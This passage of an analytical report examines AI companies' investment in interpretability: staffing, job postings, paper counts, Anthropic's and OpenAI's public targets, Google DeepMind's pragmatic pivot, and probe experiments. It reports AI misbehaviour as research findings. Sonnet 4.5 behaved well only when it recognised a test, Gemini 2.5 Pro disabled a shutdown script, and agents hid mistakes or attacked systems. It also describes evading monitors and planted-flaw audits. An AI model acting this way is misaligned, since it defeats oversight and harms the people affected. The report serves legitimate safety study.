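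Readers of the post objected that the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind looked too low. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. The author replied that the count covered teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability. He or she conceded that it could be too low, because the companies were growing quickly and many other employees might work on safety some of the time.

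Another reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising. In 2022 the author estimated that the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 the estimate for 2016 was over 100. If each new survey finds people the previous one missed, the latest has probably missed some too. The reader suggested that the true numbers were 50 to 100% higher, which would mean 60 to 80 people at Anthropic instead of 40.

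Much of the revision came from a change of method, which weakens this objection. The 2022 version assumed that an organisation started with one person and grew steadily to its current size. The 2025 version assumes that it has always had its current size, which raises the figures for early years even if the count finds no new people. The undercount may still be real, but the revisions can't show how large it is.

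Under the same assumption, the post gives Google DeepMind 30 safety staff in every year since 2010 and Anthropic 40 in every year since 2021, so it can't show whether either team grew. The figures therefore can't test the claim that profit pays for understanding, which implies that interpretability teams grow with sales.

The assumption also affects the headline growth rate of 21% a year for technical safety staff, because early figures that are too high make later growth look too slow. One reader compared the 21% with a rough guess of 30 to 40% for capabilities staff and concluded that safety was falling behind. If safety staff actually grew by 35% a year, they may have kept pace.

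### A share of Anthropic's staff

Working out what share of a company's staff forty people represent requires its total headcount at about the same time. Observer puts Anthropic's headcount at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025.

- With the original count, safety's share of staff is 40 out of 2,300, or 1.7%.
- With twice as many people, as the reader's larger correction would imply, it is 80 out of 2,300, or 3.5%.

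Interpretability's share would be lower in either case if some of these people do other safety work.

The total has since grown so fast that both percentages are probably out of date. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206% on a year earlier, and that revenue per employee over twelve months was $6.6 million. The growth rate implies revenue of about $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives $4.59 billion for the whole of 2025, which leaves about $2.1 billion for the last quarter. Revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was therefore about $35 billion, or about 5,300 employees at $6.6 million each. If Anthropic divided by its average headcount, it had more than 5,300 employees by the end of those twelve months.

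If Anthropic still had 40 people doing safety research in September 2026, they would have been 0.8% of its staff. Anthropic would have had to add about 50 safety researchers in nine months to keep their share at 1.7%. It may well have done so, since its total staff more than doubled in that time.

A reader of the post quoted a total of about 3,000 OpenAI employees in 2025, up from about 300 in 2021. Fifteen safety researchers would be 0.5% of the 2025 total, and 30 would be 1%. Even 1% is below the lower estimate for Anthropic, but the counts are rough, so the difference might be smaller than it appears.

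Safety's share of research staff would be a better guide to priorities than its share of all staff, because the totals above include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and hiring them doesn't take anyone away from interpretability. If a quarter of Anthropic's 2,300 employees were researchers, or 575 people, safety would have had 7% of them on the low count and 14% on the high one. The quarter is only an assumption, but the result suggests that safety could have a larger share of Anthropic's researchers than of its AI R&D compute, of which it had about 6% in one week of July 2026.

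Pay probably isn't the reason the teams are small. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue per employee just behind Nvidia's $7.2 million, the highest of ten large American media and technology firms. If an interpretability researcher costs $1 million a year, another 40 would cost Anthropic about 0.1% of its revenue. They would also need chips, which are scarcer than money, and there may not be 40 more people with the right skills looking for a job. But a company that expected even modest sales from understanding its models better would have good reason to try to hire them.

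### What the companies advertise for

Companies write and publish their own job advertisements, so there is no need to guess a team's size from its papers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) collected the open roles at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in early March 2026 for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. They sorted the roles by type of work and, for Anthropic and OpenAI, compared each category's share of openings with its share a year earlier.

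| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Helping customers adopt AI, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

Sales had become the largest category at both companies. The fastest growth was in technical sales jobs, which involve helping customers find uses for AI and fit it into their business. Denain and Hutcheson give no separate figure for safety or interpretability, but interpretability's share can't have exceeded the 12% and 7% that went to research, and was probably far smaller.

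These shares of vacancies reflect the growth a company intends. A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or new with no members yet. One advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or to none. A team that keeps its staff for years and recruits through personal contacts may advertise nothing, and interpretability is a small enough field for that to be common.

Research jobs can fall as a share of a company's vacancies even when the company is trying to hire more researchers. Suppose a company advertised 60 research jobs among 300 vacancies one year and 84 among 700 the next. Research would fall from 20% of vacancies to 12%, although the company was looking for 24 more researchers.

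The only count of interpretability openings is much rougher. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated personal newsletter, sorts the vacancies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic had three roles dedicated to interpretability. OpenAI had an alignment team that was not publicly hiring, and only 7 research vacancies across 10 named research teams. The newsletter offers several possible explanations for OpenAI's low number, including full teams and private recruitment.

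The two studies disagree enough to cast doubt on the counts in their smaller categories. Denain and Hutcheson found that 21 openings for chip development made up 3% of OpenAI's listed roles, which implies about 700 roles in total and about 50 in research. The newsletter counted 708 roles at three companies together and 7 research roles at OpenAI. OpenAI may have advertised many more jobs by March, but the two studies may also have defined "research" differently. One study could easily classify an interpretability engineer who builds tools for handling activations under research, and the other under infrastructure. A different classification might therefore have raised the count of Anthropic's openings from three to six, but is unlikely to have raised it to sixty.

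Comparisons with Google DeepMind need more care because Google's existing sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, so DeepMind needs few salespeople of its own. In the newsletter's count, 36% of DeepMind's openings were in research and 6% in sales, while sales made up about 40% of openings at the other two. Any research team will therefore look larger as a share of DeepMind than as a share of Anthropic, even if the two companies value it equally. At xAI, Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for people who produce or label training data. Those jobs help to shape a model's behaviour, but their number doesn't indicate how many people study its internals.

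The growth in adoption jobs is the most useful finding for assessing the claim that understanding pays. Both companies responded to customers' difficulties by recruiting more engineers to work with those customers. These engineers can write better instructions, connect the model to the right documents or test it on the customer's own cases without understanding the model's internals. This is weak evidence that companies can sell reliability without understanding their models, because many customers' problems have nothing to do with faults in the model. For example, a bank may need an engineer to get its old database to work with Claude, however much Anthropic knows about Claude's features.

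### What the papers count

Papers are easier to count than people, and the counts go back further. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats racial harm, classifies 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. It then rechecked the safety and ethics candidates with more detailed instructions, dropped those in which safety or ethics was only a side note, and assigned each remaining paper a subfield.

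| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Interpretability and understanding, share of safety papers | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| The same, in papers (calculated) | 19 | About 417 |
| The same, as a share of all accepted papers (calculated) | 0.3% | 2.1% |

Interpretability's share of safety research fell, though its share of machine learning research as a whole rose. The number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold in five years, but other safety work grew even faster. Papers on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling, which include work on attacking models to find their weaknesses and training them to behave better, rose from about 6 to about 770, or from 18% of safety papers to 60%. Interpretability still remained the largest single subfield of safety over the whole period.

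The 55.9% is uncertain because it is based on only 34 safety papers from 2020. Moving three of them to another subfield would lower the share to 47%, and Silva marks the shares for years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. If the 34 were a random sample of research at the time, the true share could plausibly have been 40 to 70%. Even 40% is well above 32.5%, so the share probably did fall, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

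The result also depends on what counts as interpretability. Silva includes work that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even in toy models. Explanations meant for people affected by a decision go under ethics, and explanations of narrow models, such as one that reads X-rays, go under reliability. Another study, which covered some of the same conferences, put 344 of the same papers under "explainability", and Silva's method classed only 19% of them as safety. A broader definition would give more papers in every year and perhaps a different trend. The sorting was fairly consistent within Silva's definitions, since a second language model chose the same group of subfields for 85% of the papers in a test sample.

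Silva links the shift to the arrival of chat models, which gave researchers something new to attack and constrain once millions of people were using them. Behavioural work is also easier from outside a company. A graduate student can test a commercial chatbot by typing into it, but can't inspect the activations of a model whose weights the developer keeps secret. The shift may therefore reflect what academics had access to more than what developers found useful.

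Few of the papers deal with anything close to fixing a product. Only 0.8% of the safety papers drew on evidence from deployed systems, while 94% relied on automated metrics such as benchmark scores. Even a large number of interpretability papers would be weak evidence of whether engineers use the methods when a customer complains.

The count does not separate companies from universities. It also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, where companies publish much of their interpretability research. Anthropic's 2024 account of shuffling 100 terabytes of activations, for example, appeared on its own website, so a conference count would not include it.

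In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams grouped the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022 according to their research approach. Mechanistic interpretability was among the most common approaches. Because some research stays unpublished for good reasons, such as to avoid helping attackers, they also considered how strong an incentive the companies had to pursue each approach.

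### Why papers overstate safety's share

Companies publish safety research more freely than capabilities research because a new training method loses its commercial value once competitors have it. A company can benefit when rivals adopt its safety methods, since an accident at one of them can hurt the whole industry. Safety papers also improve a company's reputation and help it recruit researchers who want credit for their work.

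Counting papers can greatly overstate safety's share of a developer's research if the developer keeps more of its capabilities work secret. Suppose a company has 60 safety researchers and 940 capabilities researchers, and each finishes one project a year. If it publishes 80% of the safety projects and 10% of the capabilities projects, it releases 48 safety papers and 94 capabilities papers. A reader who counts papers would conclude that safety makes up a third of the company's research, although only 6% of its researchers work on safety.

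This bias also affects trends. If the same company began publishing only 5% of its capabilities projects, safety's share of its papers would rise from 34% to 51% even if its staff kept doing the same work. Anyone using paper counts to show that a developer has increased its investment in safety would first have to show that its publication policy stayed the same.

Interpretability is probably subject to the same bias, with one exception. If Anthropic's researchers found a way to use a model's internals to make it noticeably more reliable than its rivals, the company would have a commercial reason to keep the method secret. A shortage of papers about fixing products with interpretability is therefore weaker evidence against the commercial claim than it first appears.

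Counting only safety papers avoids the comparison with capabilities research, but companies also publish a larger share of some kinds of safety work than of others. A paper on how a company detects attempts to build weapons could help people evade detection, while a paper on a model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge reveals little sensitive information. Interpretability may therefore make up a larger share of a company's published safety papers than of its safety work.

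### When agents do the research

Staff counts are becoming harder to interpret because AI models do a growing share of AI research under human direction. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports figures from Anthropic's amended S-1. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude also runs experiments, processes training data and automates evaluations and safety audits.

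In April 2026, Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, exceeded its monthly spending on staff for the first time. This value had grown more than 250-fold between January and September. The comparison makes agents look more expensive relative to staff than they are, because Anthropic does not pay its own list prices and the staff figure leaves out stock-based pay, which can be a large part of what AI researchers earn. In the first half of the year, Anthropic earned nearly $7 in revenue for each dollar of serving costs. At that ratio, Claude's work in April would have cost the company about a seventh of its payroll.

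The 45-fold increase also needs caution. An agent can write a thousand lines of code where a person would have written fifty, and an interpretability researcher who runs 45 times as many experiments may not learn 45 times as much. But even if only part of the increase translates into results, headcount is misleading if the increase differs between teams.

The same staff list can correspond to different shares of research effort, depending on how much work agents do in each area. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 50, or 5%, work on interpretability. If agents do as much work as one extra researcher for each person in interpretability and three for each person elsewhere, interpretability has the equivalent of 100 researchers out of 3,900, or 2.6%. If agents instead add three for each person in interpretability and one for each person elsewhere, it has 200 out of 2,100, or 9.5%.

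There are reasons to expect either. Much capabilities work has a clear score for an agent to improve, such as a benchmark result or the speed of a program. Working out what a feature means is harder to score, since a wrong explanation can look convincing. Anthropic also has a strong commercial motive to use agents for capabilities work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus, describes AI that helps to build better AI as the company's core business plan. But in 2024 Anthropic named engineering as a main bottleneck in scaling up interpretability, and agents have most visibly sped up engineering.

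Limited evidence suggests that safety work uses agents more heavily than other AI R&D does. In Anthropic's July snapshot, safety's share of agent-driven R&D compute was twice its share of all AI R&D compute. If interpretability researchers use agents that heavily too, a count of people would understate their effort, but automated evaluations may account for most of the difference between the two shares.

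## Public interpretability targets and how they have changed

Anthropic has set the clearest public goal for interpretability. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. By December 2026 it was routinely using interpretability in its safety assessments, but it does not appear to have published any measurement of how close it is to the goal. Over the same period, the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind both stopped making a full understanding of neural networks their main aim.

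### What would count as meeting the 2027 goal

Amodei did not define "reliably", "most" or "problems". The deadline is also unclear, because "by 2027" could mean by the start of that year, which was a few weeks away in December 2026, or by its end.

Amodei said Anthropic hopes eventually to give a frontier model a "brain scan" that would probably reveal many kinds of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Developers would scan the model, retrain it and scan it again. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming this reliable within 5 to 10 years, or around the early 2030s. The 2027 goal is therefore either less demanding than the brain scan or set earlier than his own forecast supports.

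The word "problems" is the hardest to interpret. A model might have 19 minor kinds of fault and one serious one, a tendency to sabotage code when nobody is watching. A tool that found only the 19 minor faults would detect 95% of the problems but miss the serious one. Also, nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so nobody can calculate what share a tool has found.

Researchers can get around the missing list by planting flaws themselves. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Amodei described an early exercise of this kind at Anthropic, in which several teams found the flaw and some made good use of interpretability tools. However, a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident in ordinary training.

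"Reliably" has to cover false alarms as well as misses. If a tool checks a model for 1,000 possible problems, of which 10 are real, it might detect 8 of the 10 but also raise false alarms on 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Engineers would then investigate about six false alarms for each real problem the tool found. A busy team might soon learn to ignore it, even though it detects 80% of real problems.

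It also matters how much interpretability contributes to detecting faults. If testers find a fault by reading transcripts and a probe then confirms it, interpretability has added confidence but found nothing new. A fair test would compare investigators who have white-box tools with equally skilled investigators who don't.

Anthropic could make the goal checkable by committing to meet a target such as this one by the end of 2027. An outside group would plant faults in 50 copies of the company's newest model, and another 50 copies would have none. Investigators using white-box tools would have to find at least 60% of the planted faults, including at least half of those that behavioural testers miss, and report faults in no more than 5 of the clean copies. These numbers are invented, and others might be better, but an outsider could tell whether the company had met them.

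### What Anthropic has reported so far

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment. All the company's recent system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks, include evidence from interpretability. This suggests regular use, which is necessary for the 2027 goal but far from sufficient.

The best-known result concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's existing alignment tests found misbehaviour in 0% of cases. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference while the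 model ran made it less likely to treat the situation as a test, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

This is progress towards detecting problems, because the ordinary tests had missed the misbehaviour completely, but it doesn't establish a detection rate. The 8% may be too low, because the intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, or too high, because altering activations can have side effects. Google DeepMind's researchers regard ruling out these side effects as a core difficulty in such work.

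### The roadmap goal that Anthropic retired

Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The 2027 goal was not on it in May or October 2026. The May version mentioned interpretability in a broader alignment goal due on 1 October. Anthropic promised to make its assessments of Claude's behaviour "incorporate findings from our interpretability research", to check its methods on intentionally misaligned models, and to publish the results.

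On 19 October Anthropic retired that goal. It had met the interpretability part by including interpretability evidence in its system cards, although a single paragraph on a probe might have been enough. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, but less extensively than it had intended. It had also tried a separate review of its training data, which found nothing that existing checks had missed, and had stopped running it routinely.

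Anthropic said it wanted more time to consider which goals work best for alignment. The dated goals that remain cover security, automated investigation of attacks, monitoring of internal AI development and two policy proposals, and none mentions interpretability. Anthropic still expects to be conducting systematic alignment audits by the time its models can automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. But it has not committed to any particular use of interpretability in those audits.

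Another goal on the roadmap was more demanding. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company had only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027. It finished in October 2026. Its automated system beat the best human entry on 23 of 24 combinations of a question and a safety filter, and tied on the other. Anthropic could run a similar contest for interpretability between investigators with and without access to a model's internals.

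Even a precise roadmap goal would not bind Anthropic. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's commentary on the policy behind the roadmap, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. The company has promised to try not to weaken goals just because it can't meet them. It retired the alignment goal without announcing a replacement, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it kept that promise.

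Anthropic's October Public Benefit Report (2026) measures the company's progress towards five broad outcomes. The first is "The technical problems of AI safety are solved", which is much more ambitious than detecting most model problems and would be even harder to check.

### Google DeepMind's move to "pragmatic interpretability"

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering, which means explaining everything a network computes and how. It would instead try to solve specific problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) go well, an approach it called "pragmatic interpretability".

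Part of the reason was that the researchers thought ambitious work, including their own, had progressed too slowly. They listed several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders reproduce a model's activations with a sizeable error that shows no sign of disappearing. When researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first part did. Models also work through long chains of thought, use software tools and respond to the results, so explaining how a network chooses one word covers very little of what an agent does in an hour. Networks designed to be understandable from the start remain too expensive at the frontier.

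The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because the autoencoders often did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, from Astral Codex Ten, describes a related problem in which teams that mapped the same model reported different results.

The researchers also saw new opportunities in current models, which show signs of scheming, cheating on tasks and noticing that they are being tested. Researchers can experiment on these models directly, whereas earlier work on such behaviour was mostly speculative because the models were too limited to show it.

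Google DeepMind now judges a project by its results on a "proxy task", a concrete task on today's models that stands in for a larger aim. If the aim is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The researchers ask in advance whether success on the task would convince them that they had made progress towards the larger aim. If it would not, they choose another task.

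Proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector might score perfectly on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss any model that lies without announcing it. The team therefore recommends regularly looking for ways a method could succeed at a task without achieving the task's aim.

The approach leaves some room for open-ended exploration. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team's leader, Neel Nanda, puts the limit at about two weeks. Researchers then look for an objective task that could show whether they have found something true and useful, and usually move on if they can't find one.

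The team also tries the simplest methods first, even if they do not involve a model's internals. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and received a message saying it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they added an instruction that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

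The researchers found a plausible cause and confirmed it by changing the prompt, without examining any activations. They had not established why the network sometimes prioritised the maths, but they no longer needed to know that to answer their question. This is evidence that developers can diagnose at least some root causes without interpretability. If specialists in model internals start with black-box methods, product engineers with a deadline will probably do the same.

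### Anthropic's change a year later

Anthropic's team had already been working in a similar way. Google DeepMind's researchers used the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as their main example of pragmatic work, but noted that Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic had a different style, tending to explore a puzzling behaviour freely and use objective tasks mainly as a final check. The Sonnet work began when the group wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards believing it was in real use.

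On 3 December 2026 the team officially announced a change in priorities that had taken place over the previous year. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, its main aim had been to break networks into understandable components and describe how these work together, but it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

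One reason is that developers may be losing their easiest way to monitor models. As models improve, they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier agent that deleted a log to hide a mistake might have written that it was doing so. If a later model deletes the log without comment, a monitor that reads only text has little evidence of the motive, but one that reads activations might still detect an intention to conceal.

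AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team has also put considerable effort into investigating such incidents. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which features of the situation influenced it, and Anthropic needs to explain the causes to the public. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

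The team's current projects follow from these needs. It is developing ways to monitor misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and continuing basic research on how models think and how training in some situations affects their behaviour in others. The research on training could help Anthropic predict the effects of training before it releases a model.

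The new agenda arguably fits the 2027 goal better than the old one did. Amodei's goal was to detect most problems, and a monitor can detect deception even if no one understands the whole network. But a fuller explanation, which might have shown that a model had no serious problems left to find, is no longer the team's main aim.

Anthropic has also continued to publish work on the older tools. Its *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) includes new work on sparse autoencoders by members of its fellowship programme.

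### OpenAI's aims and the developers without a target

In July 2023, OpenAI set out to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, a deadline that would also have fallen in 2027. Its superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research, and to check that system partly through automated interpretability, which uses AI to search a model's internals for signs of trouble.

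The company had published an early version of the method two months earlier. GPT-4 read passages of text along with the activations of one neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations. They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Only a little over 1,000 explanations, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

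The four-year deadline largely stopped mattering when OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, but interpretability research continued. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small language models they had trained with nearly all weights fixed at zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest part of a model that could do a given task. When a model had to close quoted text in a computer program, for example, a handful of components recorded whether the opening quotation mark was single or double and copied it to the end. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything else, but it failed when they removed those components.

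This is close to the complete explanation that Google DeepMind's team had stopped pursuing, but only for very simple tasks. The researchers estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, which rules out training a commercial model this way. OpenAI hoped to extract similar circuits from ordinary models or make the training more efficient, and to gradually interpret more of a model's behaviour, but it set no date for doing so.

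Interpretability is less prominent in OpenAI's later account of how it checks its models. *How we measure alignment*, published after GPT-6.2's release, describes three approaches: fixed tests for known faults, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI found that some models which often reason about being tested heeded warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, which gives OpenAI some reason to keep using behavioural tests to compare models, even though the models can often recognise them.

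| Developer | Most specific public aim | Target date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Interpretability that can reliably detect most model problems | 2027 | In regular use, with no apparent measure of progress |
| Anthropic | Alignment assessments that include interpretability findings | 1 October 2026 | Findings included; wider goal retired |
| OpenAI | Aligned superintelligence, checked partly by automated interpretability | Mid-2027 | Team dissolved in 2024 |
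| OpenAI | Circuits that explain a growing part of a model's behaviour | None | Shown on simple tasks in small models |
| Google DeepMind | Useful results on proxy tasks | None | Projects judged one at a time |
| Meta and xAI | None apparent | None | None apparent |

Meta and xAI do not appear to have set a public target for interpretability, though they may have internal ones. The lack of a public target is not a reliable sign of a small effort, since Google DeepMind has a well-known team but no deadline.

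### Nanda's argument about reliability

Nanda doubts that interpretability can become reliable enough to rule out deception in very advanced AI. He explained why in 2025, in response to arguments like Amodei's, which he had once accepted. According to these arguments, developers must look inside a model to find out whether it is deceiving them, because it could fake its answers much more easily than its thoughts.

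Nanda now thinks the argument holds black-box methods to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. Researchers' tools for reading activations have errors, and networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns that the tools only partly separate. If investigators search for deception and find none, the model may be honest, or its deception may be in the part they can't read. Nanda also finds it generally implausible that anyone could be highly confident about a complicated property of a complicated system in situations nobody can predict.

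He tentatively suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might need a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Amodei's goal of detecting "most" problems is far lower, so both men could be right. A tool that finds 70% of a model's faults with few false alarms could meet a reasonable interpretation of the 2027 goal and still fall far short of guaranteeing that a superintelligent model is safe.

Nanda concludes that developers should combine many imperfect methods, including interpretability. They can have a second model read the chain of thought, question several copies of a model and look for inconsistencies, or set up situations that tempt a model to misbehave. Interpretability is a valuable addition because it may fail in different cases from the other methods.

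How much a probe adds to reading transcripts depends on how often the two methods miss the same deceptive acts. Suppose people reading transcripts miss 20% of deceptive acts and a probe misses 40%. If the misses are unrelated, adding the probe reduces the share that goes undetected from 20% to 8%. If the probe misses everything the readers miss, the share stays at 20%. Even 8% is 80 times the failure rate that Nanda's standard would allow.

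Probes are likely to miss some of the same deception that transcript readers miss, because people often label a probe's training examples by reading transcripts, and they won't label deception they don't recognise. For an independent check, developers would need to train and test probes on cases that text alone does not reveal, such as models with planted flaws.

Nanda makes an exception for a future in which AI systems do large amounts of interpretability research themselves, because he doesn't think he can predict what they would discover. He also thinks safeguards too weak for superintelligence could be very useful on the powerful systems that come before it.

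### Retreat, or earlier results

Critics see the changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic as a retreat from understanding, and some of the evidence supports them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that the most important scientific breakthroughs come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted the benefits of their theories. The reader complained that "everyone sure seems to have given up" on solving alignment, but considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than much other safety work. Others replied that most progress comes from incremental improvements, which can greatly reduce risk even if they never solve the whole problem.

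*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that the pragmatic approach makes interpretability compete on practical tasks with black-box methods, which avoid the considerable effort of building tools for a model's internals. Interpretability projects then survive only if they outperform those methods, whether or not they have explained anything. Over time, a team could become very good at altering models' behaviour while learning little about how the models work.

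Google DeepMind's approach gives a partial answer, because a proxy task can test understanding. One such task is finding a model's hidden goal. Another is predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour, as its researchers did with Gemini's resistance to shutdown. Both tasks reward a correct explanation. By contrast, researchers can suppress a model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a direction from its activations, even if they have only a rough idea of what they have changed.

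The changes are a retreat from the goal of complete understanding, but the case that they are also a retreat from understanding faults is much weaker. One of the Anthropic team's main projects is now tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, which a developer needs to do to repair a product. A full map of a network might eventually have explained every fault at once, but nobody was close to having one.

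The evidence on whether profit drove the changes is mixed. If customers paid for understanding, companies would probably keep or tighten their interpretability goals. Anthropic instead retired the only roadmap goal that mentioned interpretability, a week before it published a prospectus showing a fourteenfold rise in half-yearly revenue. It does not seem to have lost any business over the softer goal. But few customers probably knew the goal existed, and both teams attribute their new priorities to safety needs rather than sales.

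The new work may still be easier to sell than the old. A company whose AI agent has broken into a stranger's server will want to know why before it uses the agent again, and it can't wait ten years for a full examination of the model's internals. If models write down less of their reasoning, text-based monitors would catch less, so businesses that rely on agents may also want monitors that read activations.

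A team with a short horizon would also have less reason to spend months searching a model for problems that have not yet caused an incident, and this effect would be hard to see in a developer's results. Nanda found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, but were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of. A team that has to show results within 18 months will usually start from a fault somebody has already noticed, which favours the simpler methods.

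## Experiments comparing internal analysis with behavioural methods

In direct comparisons, good black-box tools have usually found hidden faults at least as well as white-box ones. Ordinary retraining has also fixed many faults without anyone looking for their internal cause. White-box tools have done best at the narrower job of helping investigators work out why a model misbehaves when they can't search its training data.

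Nearly all of these experiments use faults that the researchers planted or chose in advance, and most use models weaker than the best commercial ones.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect prompts in which a user wants something harmful. Their detectors used the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. One detector was an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in an activation, while the others could use only a few of the autoencoder's features, sometimes just one.

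The researchers expected the restricted detectors to work better on unfamiliar prompts. If most of the harmful prompts in a training set happen to be short, a probe may learn to detect short prompts rather than harmful ones. A detector that can use only, for example, a feature for violence is less likely to rely on length.

They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by only asking the model to repeat the text in capital letters. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. Detectors with a single feature did much worse. Those with about 20 features fitted the training prompts well but lost accuracy on the unfamiliar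 ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Retraining the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

One reason is that the autoencoder loses information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the activations themselves.

The autoencoder did help them find a flaw in their own data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before the final comparison, and the fix helped the linear probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper that covered many more datasets, found that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws. Adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary detectors also gave no consistent improvement.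 Results like these contributed to Google DeepMind's decision to give autoencoders lower priority.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the experiment showed about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, one that split activations into human concepts with nothing missing, might not produce detectors that handle unfamiliar prompts better. He also argued that using a linear probe only to sort prompts isn't interpretability, because people learn nothing from the direction it finds. In his view, the probe's success suggests that developers have less need for interpretability in general than they thought.

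A developer can sell a safer product with a probe that reads the model's activations and still not know how the model recognises harmful intent, which matters for the claim that understanding pays. The comparison was also between two white-box methods, so it can't show whether either would beat a second model that reads only the prompt.

### The auditing game

In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams searched a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 for a hidden objective. Amodei cited the exercise as early evidence for interpretability.

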